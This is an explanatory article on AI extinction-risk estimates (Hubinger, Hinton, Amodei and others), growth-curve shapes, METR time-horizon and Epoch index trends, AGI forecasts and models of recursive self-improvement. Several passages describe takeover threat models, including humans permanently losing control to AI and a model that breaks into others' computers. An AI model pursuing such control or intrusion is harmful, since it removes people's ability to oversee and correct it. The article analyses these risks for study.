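# Exponential AI growth scenarios and estimates of extinction risk

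## Growth rates, extinction and conditional probability: the basic terms

Some AI researchers and heads of AI companies believe that artificial intelligence could cause human extinction, and some of them have estimated the probability. Such an estimate is informally called p(doom), where "p" stands for probability. It depends partly on how quickly a person expects AI to improve, and partly on how dangerous they think AI would be at a given level of ability. One person may expect AI systems to double in ability every few months for ten years, while another expects progress to stall next year. A single percentage combines beliefs about speed and danger, so two people can give very different estimates without knowing which of the two they disagree about.

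The subject reached a mass audience in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, resigned and publicly warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Within days news outlets were printing, side by side, p(doom) figures from three people who had answered different questions: more than 10% from Evan Hubinger, 10% from Geoffrey Hinton and 25% from Dario Amodei.

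### What the public figures cover

Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to act as people intend), gave the most specific figure in a reply to Coxon on X. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes the post: AI "could kill all humans", and "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." His estimate therefore covers the death of every human by about September 2036, and he gives a lower bound but no upper bound. Financial Express pointed out that the figure is his own, not Anthropic's. According to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), he called the extinction risk from present chatbots low and said he was worried about "superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human,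 and recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, which then do the same. It is unclear from the post whether the figure allows for governments or companies slowing AI development, and MyJoyOnline noted that he did not explain how the deaths would happen.

On 9 September the BBC presenter Victoria Derbyshire asked Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on machine learning, whether he too put the chance of AI killing every human in the next ten years above 10%, according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026). In the fullest version of his reply, published in NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, he said that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", that it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%, and that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. He was therefore judging Hubinger's estimate, with the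 outcome and period Hubinger had chosen, rather than offering his own.

Hinton has given similar percentages for different outcomes and periods. In December 2024 he gave a 10% to 20% chance of extinction within three decades, according to Irish Examiner's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity*. About two weeks after the BBC interview, he gave 10–20% for "catastrophic harm" and described it as a gut feeling, as NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call* reports. If a 10–20% risk over thirty years were spread evenly, it would be roughly 3.5–7% per decade, so 10% within ten years is a more alarming claim than the older one, even though the percentage is the same or lower. But this arithmetic deserves only limited weight, because Hinton says he gives numbers to convey that the risk is serious, in the way that nobody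 would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, in an interview that Infobae's *El ‘padrino de la IA’ advierte sobre el desarrollo de esta tecnología* (2026) relays.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave his 25% a year earlier, on 17 September 2025. Asked by an interviewer for his p(doom), he said he hated the term, then gave "a 25% chance that things go really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), the original report, defines p(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity. But according to Axios's own post with the video clip, which Windows Central reproduces, the interviewer asked for the probability that AI "ends in disaster". Amodei gave no definition or date. His two percentages add up to 100, which leaves no room for a middling future, so he was probably speaking loosely. In 2023 he had been similarly vague, putting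 the risk that things "will go wrong" at "maybe 10% or 20%", as Fortune (2023) reported.

The figures in the list do not show that Amodei is more than twice as worried as Hubinger. If only a third of Amodei's probability of things going "really, really badly" were for everyone dying, his extinction estimate would be about 8%, which is below Hubinger's lower bound, and it would still have no deadline.

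The same trouble affects the comparison with the best-known sceptic of that month. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said there was a "0 per cent chance" of the end of the world, and reporters set this against Hinton's 10–20%. But Hindustan Times' *‘0 per cent chance’* quotes the whole remark, and Huang was talking about 2030. A person could accept his zero for 2030 and Hinton's old range for the next thirty years without contradiction. (Huang does reject Hinton's figure too, so the two men really disagree. The two numbers just don't measure by how much.)

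### Extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe

*Extinction* is the death of all humans. *Existential catastrophe* includes extinction and any equally permanent loss, such as humans permanently losing control of their future to AI systems. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys panels of experts and forecasters, defines *global catastrophe* as the death of more than 10% of people within five years. That is more than 800 million deaths in a population of a little over eight billion.

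Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, so a consistent forecaster cannot give extinction the higher probability. Global catastrophe overlaps with both categories but does not fully contain either. A plague that killed a fifth of humanity would be a global catastrophe, but it would not be existential if the survivors rebuilt. An AI takeover that left nearly everyone alive but permanently powerless would be existential without meeting the 10% threshold for a global catastrophe. Even extinction could fail to meet that threshold if it happened slowly over a century.

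The choice of term can change a risk estimate substantially. Suppose a forecaster gives 3% to AI quickly killing everyone, 5% to a permanent loss of control in which few people die, and 4% to a disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity but from which the rest recover. Her estimate is 3% for extinction, 8% (3 + 5) for existential catastrophe and 7% (3 + 4) for global catastrophe. A journalist could report any of the three as her p(doom).

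Public statements often conflate these outcomes. Samuel Marks, a colleague of Hubinger's, wrote in the same exchange of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", which is close to existential catastrophe. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board that week, saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", a phrase that Chivers (2026) placed under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Christiano's own 2023 estimate, according to Bove (2023) in *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’*, was a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover that leaves many or most humans dead, an outcome short of extinction.

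The philosopher Toby Ord also gives a figure of about 10%, but for a different outcome and period from Hubinger's. His estimate is for existential catastrophe from "unaligned artificial intelligence" over the next hundred years. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* notes that Ord does not seem to state precisely what "unaligned AI" covers. The shorthand "x-risk" is also ambiguous. It usually stands for existential risk, but the mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, uses it only for extinction by AI, as he states at the start.

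### Four shapes of growth

The most common word for the speed of AI development is "exponential". CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI is a warning* (2026) reports that Amodei used it in a September 2026 interview. In ordinary speech the word means "very fast", but in mathematics it describes the shape of a growth curve, so a quantity can grow exponentially and still grow slowly, like money in a savings account.

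The table shows four ways a measure of AI capability could continue after rising from 1 today to 2 in two years.

| Year | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Levelling-off (ceiling of 10) | 1 | 2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 7.4 | 8.7 |
| Exponential | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Faster-than-exponential | 1 | 2 | 8 | 64 | 1,024 | 32,768 |

Linear growth adds the same amount in each period, here 1 every two years. Exponential growth multiplies by the same amount in each period, so the quantity's *doubling time*, the time it takes to double, stays constant, here at two years. In faster-than-exponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before. In the row above, the quantity doubles once in the first two years, twice in the next two, and then three, four and five times in the following two-year periods. Levelling-off growth follows an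 S-shaped curve, with gains that increase at first and then shrink as the measure nears a ceiling.

All four rows agree for the first two years. At year four, the exponential row is at 4 and the levelling-off row is at 3.6, a gap that any measurement noise could hide. By year ten, the exponential row is nearly four times as high. A good fit to past data is therefore weak evidence about the end of the decade.

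Faster-than-exponential growth can reach infinity in a finite time. If the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the last, the doublings take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years. This sum approaches 4, so the quantity would become infinite after four years. No real quantity can do this, so the pattern must break before then, and anyone who uses such a curve should explain what breaks it and when.

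The shape also depends on the scale. If we count doublings instead of the quantity itself, the exponential row becomes 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which plots as a straight line. One person can therefore call progress linear while another calls the same progress exponential, and both can be right about the measure they are using.

The claim that AI is "speeding up" is also ambiguous. Amodei wrote on 12 September 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. Growth is still exponential, at a higher rate, if the doubling time dropped once and then held steady, but it is faster than exponential if the doubling time keeps shrinking. The two produce very different results over ten years, but they are very hard to tell apart from a few months of data.

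### Date, rate and takeoff

When people call AI progress "fast", they may be referring to a *timeline*, the date when a person expects a stated level of AI to arrive, such as AI that can do all of software engineering. Hinton's remarks about time are mostly of this kind. According to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a Chinese report drawing on Business Insider, he used to think the catastrophe might be 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less.

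They may instead mean *steepness*, which is how fast a measure of capability rises on the way there and whether that rate is going up or down. To get a timeline from steepness, a person also needs a view of how far there is to go. Suppose one person thinks the level in question is 64 times above today's on some measure, which is six doublings, and expects a doubling every year. Another thinks it is 4,096 times above today's, which is twelve doublings, and expects one every six months. Both expect to reach it in six years, even though the second person's growth rate is twice the first's.

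Or they may mean the *takeoff period*, the time AI takes to go from one stated high level to a far higher one. Neither the date nor the earlier rate determines its length. After AI has automated software engineering, further progress might take ten years if chip factories and slow experiments set the pace, or a few months if AIs doing research at machine speed set it. Hubinger's worry about recursive self-improvement mainly concerns this period, as does Christiano's worry about AI entering a rapid cycle of self-improvement, reported in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

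If AI automates software engineering in 2028 but the next major advance takes until 2040, the first advance comes early but takeoff is slow. If AI reaches that first level only in 2045 and the next advance follows within a year, progress starts later but takeoff is fast. The claim that "fast progress is dangerous" could be true in one of these scenarios and false in the other.

### Conditional probability and the total

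A *conditional probability* is the probability of one thing assuming that another is true. It is usually written P(A | B), read as "the probability of A given B", and is defined as P(A | B) = P(A and B) ÷ P(B). It is the share of the futures in which B happens that also include A.

Some of the best-known warnings are conditional. The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, means that extinction is close to certain if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. It does not give the probability that anyone will. Christiano's statement has two conditional steps. He expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, and he says that if this happens, "most people could die".

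To get from conditional probabilities to a single overall figure, one lists scenarios that cannot both happen and that between them cover every possibility. Each scenario's probability is its weight. The total risk is each weight times the risk within that scenario, added up:

P(extinction) = P(fast) × P(extinction | fast) + P(slow) × P(extinction | slow)

In an invented example, Anna gives a 40% chance to fast progress over the next decade and 60% to slow progress. She puts the risk of extinction at 20% if progress is fast and 5% if it is slow, so her total is 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 5% = 8% + 3% = 11%. Ben gives fast progress a 90% chance but thinks people would handle it better, so he puts the risk at 12% if progress is fast and 2% if it is slow. His total is 10.8% + 0.2% = 11%. Anna and Ben would appear to agree on a list of p(doom) estimates, but Ben thinks fast progress is more likely, while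 Anna thinks both scenarios are more dangerous, and these differences happen to cancel in the totals.

The rule also shows that Hubinger's post is compatible with very different views of how dangerous superintelligence is. He considers present systems a low risk, so nearly all of his 10% must come from futures in which superintelligence arrives within the decade. If he gives that a 50% chance, his overall figure implies a 20% chance of extinction once it arrives. If he gives it a 90% chance, the implied chance of extinction is about 11%, and if he gives it a 20% chance, it is 50%.

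Forecasts of extinction caused by AI can't be checked against outcomes the way weather forecasts can. Gold (2026) points out in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that nobody has observed such an extinction and no field has a track record of predicting one. If it did happen, nobody would be left to check the forecasts. If humanity is still here in 2036, that will be the outcome considered most likely by both a forecaster who gave a 1% chance of extinction by then and one who gave 10%. It would shift the odds between them by a factor of only 0.99 ÷ 0.90, or 1.1.

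## Projecting measured capability trends over ten years

Forecasters can extrapolate AI progress from past data, which they cannot do for extinction. Most arguments about the speed of progress rely on one of two measures. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes the *time horizon*, which expresses a model's ability as the length of task it can complete. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. Either measure is easy to extend over ten years, but it is harder to judge how well the tested tasks represent other work and whether growth will follow the same curve.

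### How METR measures a time horizon

METR begins by timing people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals with about five years' experience on average to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it relies on estimates instead. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

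P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the value of t at which the formula gives ½. METR also reports an 80% horizon, the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

Much of the recent debate concerns Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR tested in March 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives its 50% horizon as "at least 16 hours", while the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives its 80% horizon as only 3 hours and 6 minutes. Those two points imply a β of about 0.84, and extrapolating the same curve would put the model's 95% horizon at roughly half an hour. METR does not report horizons at very high success rates such as 99%, because it would need many more short tasks and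 a few broken ones could spoil the result. The extrapolation still lends some support to the AI critic Marcus's complaint, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, that 50% is a low bar. A higher bar would change the length of the horizon more than its growth rate, since METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80%.

A 16-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. It doesn't mean that the AI can do whatever a person does in 16 hours. METR's human testers start each task without knowing the project, like a new contractor, and someone who already knew it might need far less time. The tasks are also unusually tidy, in that a computer can score them, they involve no dealings with other people or agents, and few of them punish mistakes. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that the human times come from a very small and biased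 sample. If that bias doubled the measured length of every task, for example, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be unaffected. A bias that grew with task length would distort the trend too.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other kinds of work, such as self-driving and operating a computer, and found similar exponential trends but horizons of very different lengths. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

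### Doubling times and the 16-hour ceiling

The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a larger set of tasks and estimated doubling times of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Either a single jump in the growth rate around 2024 or a continuing acceleration could explain why the doubling time is shorter over more recent periods.

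Some of the growth in AI time horizons may be an artefact of using task length to measure difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's data and found that 2-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of length. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

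The fast pace also holds for time horizons above 30 minutes. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives horizons of 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. This 18-fold rise in 14 months implies a doubling every three and a half months. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and that uncertainty alone means the doubling time could be anywhere from two to five months.

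The intervals are so wide because METR can only estimate a model's time horizon if the model passes some tasks and fails others, and METR was running out of tasks that the best models fail. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take humans 16 hours, according to Metavert, and METR had timed people on just 5 of its 31 long tasks. The 95% interval for Mythos Preview was 8.5 to 55 hours. METR therefore added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Choices in the analysis also matter more as models approach the limit of what the tasks can measure. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that cut recent values by up to 20%. That is about a third of a doubling, or five to six weeks of progress at a four-month doubling time, so it hardly affects a ten-year projection.

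On 20 November 2026 METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports, but models did worse where the work called for judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

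### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI avoids the problem of a test that models outgrow by linking many tests together. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it draws on 41 benchmarks. The method, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Each model m gets a capability C, and each benchmark b gets a difficulty D and a slope α:

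expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α_b (C_m − D_b)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Scores from models tested on both an easy and a hard benchmark show how far apart the two are in difficulty. This lets Epoch compare a 2023 model with a 2026 model even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

The Epoch Capabilities Index has an arbitrary scale. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that Epoch fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so GPT-5's 15% higher score doesn't mean it is 15% more capable. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026) that even equal gaps on the scale need not be equal steps in ability, just as going from an IQ of 85 to 100 isn't really the same gain as going from 115 to 130. Developers can also train for particular benchmarks, which Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges can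 make some models look better than they are.

In September 2026 Epoch gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 167 on the ECI and estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. Under that rule, steady growth on the ECI means exponential growth in the horizon, and 14 points a year would be 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months. This pace closely matches METR's own doubling times, but the match is weaker confirmation than it looks because the rule comes from comparing the two measures on the same models.

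The rule also lets people estimate horizons beyond METR's ceiling. Naam reports that Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's in-house version of the index to estimate that the best available models can do 30- to 40-hour tasks. Nobody has good data on whether the rule holds for tasks that long.

Anthropic's index also provides the newest evidence of a change in speed. METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and reported on 5 November that its models' scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR thinks AI assistance caused most of this acceleration. Readers can't check the reasoning, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted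 most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam points out that Anthropic was also partly catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

The speed-up in AI capabilities may be narrower than a general index suggests. Epoch AI looked for acceleration across several measures and found it in three, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. Epoch's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that developers have targeted these fields and that computers can easily check the answers.

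### Benchmarks and real work

AI companies have begun to publish how often their agents succeed at tasks from the companies' own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents' success rate at OpenAI rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October on tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. The task length at which agents succeed half the time was therefore about two or three hours for real research at OpenAI in October, while on METR's tasks it was already at least 16 hours in March.

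The gap is wider at an 80% success rate. Naam calculates that agents reach this rate on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for faulty tasks and tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. The horizons inferred from the ECI are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

If the gap between the benchmark and real work stays at a factor of 33, or about five doublings, real work would trail the benchmark by 20 months at a four-month doubling time. Over ten years, a widening gap would matter more, because ability at real work would then have a longer doubling time. Naam argues that the gap is widening, since OpenAI's 80% task length grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. OpenAI's figures for longer tasks at least partly contradict this. By October its agents succeeded more often on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in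 March, so the task length at that success rate, which was below 80%, had more than doubled in seven months. Researchers may also hand over harder tasks as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Less than a year of data is too little to project either trend very far.

Neither the time horizon nor the ECI measures danger. A model with a 20-hour horizon that breaks into other companies' computers could be more dangerous than one with a 2,000-hour horizon that reliably does what its operators intend. The ECI pools many skills, so a model could become much better at one dangerous activity with little change in its score. No ECI score marks the point at which AI overtakes people, either. Some benchmarks are trivial for humans and hard for AI, so *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* calls placing humans and AI on a single axis "arguably quite objectionable".

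### From 16 hours to a working year

If the horizon really was 16 hours in March 2026, it would need about seven doublings to reach a working year of about 2,000 hours, which is 125 times longer (2⁷ = 128). At a constant doubling time of four months, that would take 28 months, until July 2028. At METR's fastest rate, a doubling every 89 days, it would take about 20 months, until November 2027. At METR's slowest rate, a doubling every 196 days, it would take about 45 months, until December 2029.

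The doubling time could itself change. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, n doublings take 40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months, and seven take about 21 months. The total never passes 40 months, so the horizon would become infinite in July 2029. If each doubling instead takes 10% more time than the one before, n doublings take 40 × (1.1ⁿ − 1) months, and seven take about 38 months.

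These small changes have enormous effects over ten years. Starting from 16-hour tasks, the slowing version gives about 14.5 doublings and ends at tasks of roughly 190 working years. Constant four-month doubling gives 30 doublings and ends at 8.6 million working years. Nobody could time a human on a task that long, so the measure would have lost its meaning long before then.

| Doubling time at the start | Months to 2,000 hours if constant | Doublings in ten years if constant | Doublings in ten years if each takes 10% longer | Time to infinity if each takes 10% less |
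|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 20 | 41 | 17 | 29 months |
| 4 months | 28 | 30 | 14.5 | 40 months |
| 131 days | 30 | 28 | 14 | 43 months |
| 196 days | 45 | 19 | 11 | 64 months |

Over a decade, how the doubling time changes affects the projection more than its current value does. Starting from METR's fastest rate and assuming gradual slowing gives 17 doublings, fewer than the 19 that result if the slowest rate holds constant. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the projection reaches infinity within five and a half years for every starting rate in the table.

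The shape of the growth curve is also harder to measure. From a 16-hour start with a four-month doubling time, the horizon after one year would be about 108 hours if growth is slowing, 128 if it is constant and 167 if it is speeding up. The highest of these is about one and a half times the lowest, which is a small difference compared with METR's interval for Mythos Preview, where the top is more than six times the bottom. Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours is lower than the 64 hours that constant four-month doubling would have given by November, but the difference is only about one doubling, well within the error of the starting point, so it doesn't settle the question either.

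Past data favour a constant doubling time, but not strongly enough to support a forecast to 2036. In March 2025 METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which grows faster than an exponential. METR rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no slowing, and notes that fitting one to only the early part of the curve can give wildly different estimates of where growth will level off.

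### What could slow progress down

The steady doubling has relied on inputs that have also grown quickly. Companies need more chips each year, the electricity to run them and the money to pay for both. Chip factories and power plants take years to build, so a shortage could last. The best current evidence on such limits comes from the same METR investigation at Anthropic. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). But METR has little confidence in this conclusion, having changed its mind about the obstacles several times during the investigation. The conclusion also doesn't cover the remaining nine years of a forecast to 2036.

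Spending is already growing at a rate that cannot last. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at list prices in October 2026, up 62% on September. Another year of growth at that monthly rate would bring the figure to about $780,000 a day. Extra spending also buys less as problems get harder. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment in which METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to speed up the training of a small language model. The best model achieved an improvement of about 1.5%. By METR's very uncertain estimate, human contributors cost about $2,500 per 1% improvement, and they were better value than the models above some budget no higher than $3,300. However, METR started the models from an already highly optimised version, and newer models might do better.

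Part of the recent speed may also be a one-time gain. Since 2024 developers have put much more computing power into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once this training accounts for a sizable share of spending on compute. A company can raise reinforcement learning from 1% to 50% of its computing budget only once, and after that the share can at most double. METR's November results show no such slowdown yet on tasks that a computer can check.

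Reinforcement learning also needs training tasks that can be scored clearly and quickly. Coding and mathematics supply many of these, but choosing a research direction is harder to score because it may take months of experiments to learn whether the choice was good, and even very fast AI researchers would have to wait for the results. If there are no longer enough checkable tasks, benchmark scores might keep rising for a while after AI systems' progress at research has slowed.

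Finally, people could slow AI down on purpose. The Indian Express reports that Amodei called for a voluntary global slowdown, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him while Huang and President Trump disagreed. Development has continued, and by early December OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, calls the latest frontier model. If everyone stopped for six months and then resumed at the old rate, every later date in the projection would move back by six months, and a ten-year total of 30 doublings would fall to 28.5. A rule that permanently lengthened the doubling time from four months to eight would cut the total to 15.

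### Forecasts of when AGI will arrive

Many forecasters give a date for *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), loosely AI that can match people at most intellectual work, without projecting a capability trend. Their dates range from 2027 to the next century, partly because they define AGI differently.

The Forecasting Research Institute used a demanding definition of AGI in its survey of April and May 2026. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Institute asked how likely it is that most of its panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and if so, when. The median expert gave an 80% probability. Assuming it happens before 2100, the median expert's forecast was a 50% chance by 2050 and a 25% chance by 2039. *Superforecasters*,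 generalists with a strong forecasting record, also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047 on the same assumption. After allowing for the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive before 2100, the experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and 20% by 2039.

Forecast dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) can differ by decades depending on how it is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, cites a large survey of AI researchers whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. For the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines, the median was 2116. Framing the same event differently shifted answers by another 10 to 15 years. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, whose criteria are easier to meet,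 the central dates in July 2026 were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". Definitions explain only part of the disagreement, because Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training who look at the same data still reach very different conclusions. They also find that some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years.

After METR's report on Anthropic, several forecasters moved their dates earlier, including the AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios of rapid AI progress. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Forecasts of a disaster within months remain outliers even among people who worry about AI takeover, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

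Respondents to the Forecasting Research Institute's survey predicted when an AI would first achieve 80% success on software tasks of eight hours or more. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, so this required about 2.4 doublings. Even if each doubling took 196 days, the slowest of METR's rates, AI would reach eight hours by August 2027. The median prediction was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. Most of the panel therefore expected growth to slow soon, even on the tidy software tasks where it has been fastest.

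## When AI research by AI would make growth faster than exponential

In the projections above, making each doubling time 10% shorter than the last caused the curve to reach infinity within a few years, but the 10% did not come from the data. The usual reason for expecting doubling times to shorten is that AI systems are taking over the work of improving AI. Whether this feedback loop speeds up progress depends on two opposing effects that economists have long studied in other industries. More researchers find more ideas, but the remaining ideas are harder to find.

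### The feedback equation

Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much research work a fixed stock of chips can do. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers of the same quality. Let E be the total research effort. Modellers have borrowed the following equation from growth economics:

rate of increase of A = c × E^λ × A^(1−β)

Here c is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much extra effort helps. At λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress, and below 1 it does less than that, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

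growth rate of A = c × E^λ ÷ A^β

With a fixed team of human researchers, E stays constant while A^β keeps rising, so growth slows. To keep growth exponential, a company has to keep adding people and chips.

Now suppose AI does all the research. Effort is then proportional to the software level, E = k × A, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = g × A^m, where m = λ − β

and g is the growth rate when A = 1. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because there are twice as many researchers, and divides it by 2^β, because the next ideas are harder.

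If m is above zero, each doubling of A takes less time than the one before. If m is zero, the two effects cancel and A grows exponentially. If m is below zero, A still rises without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the last. AI could therefore do all AI research without causing an explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a "self-sustaining acceleration" as one that AI systems can drive without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. It derives the condition for this in several simple models instead of assuming that full automation is enough.

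### A worked case

A starts at 1, with a growth rate that matches a doubling time of four months, so g = ln 2 ÷ 4, or about 0.173 per month. After t months, A = (1 − m × g × t)^(−1/m) for any m other than zero. For m = 0, growth is exponential and A = e^(g × t).

| Months | m = 0.2 | m = 0 | m = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 15 | 8 | 5.7 |
| 24 | 7,400 | 64 | 21 |
| 28 | 44 million | 128 | 30 |
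| 28.9 | infinite | 148 | 32 |

With m = 0.2, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before, and with m = −0.2, about 15% more. The 10% cut in the previous section corresponds to m of about 0.15. The fastest case is less than three times as high as the slowest after a year, but more than a million times as high by month 28.

The infinite entry for month 29 marks where the equation fails and is not a prediction. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field expects the real quantity to become infinite. Users of such models claim only that the curve might fit well for a while, but A could rise enormously in that time.

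Ord also notes that A measures efficiency. The equation describes a growing number of AI researchers of constant quality, so it leaves out the possibility that each one also gets cleverer. It could therefore give a lower bound on growth, if its other assumptions hold.

### Estimates of m

The most prominent recent estimate comes from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a September 2026 working paper from the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy. Chan and 21 co-authors, who include Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, argue that automating AI research could produce years of advances in months. According to Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, the working paper's central values are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so m is 0.39. In its illustration, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76% as long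 as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, the software is 512 times as good as at the start and progress is more than ten times as fast.

A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, because it means that doubling research effort more than doubles the rate of progress. In Ord's account of the standard economic model, λ is at most 1. With λ = 1 and β = 1.01, m would be −0.01 and there would be no explosion. Changing λ alone may be unfair, since the data that raised the estimate of λ may also have raised the estimate of β. A safer guide is their ratio, r = λ/β, because growth is faster than exponential whenever r is above 1. Here r is about 1.39, but Li and colleagues quote one estimate whose 90% interval runs from 0.73 to 2.09. If β stays at 1.01, that interval puts m between −0.28 and 1.1, which covers all three cases in the table.

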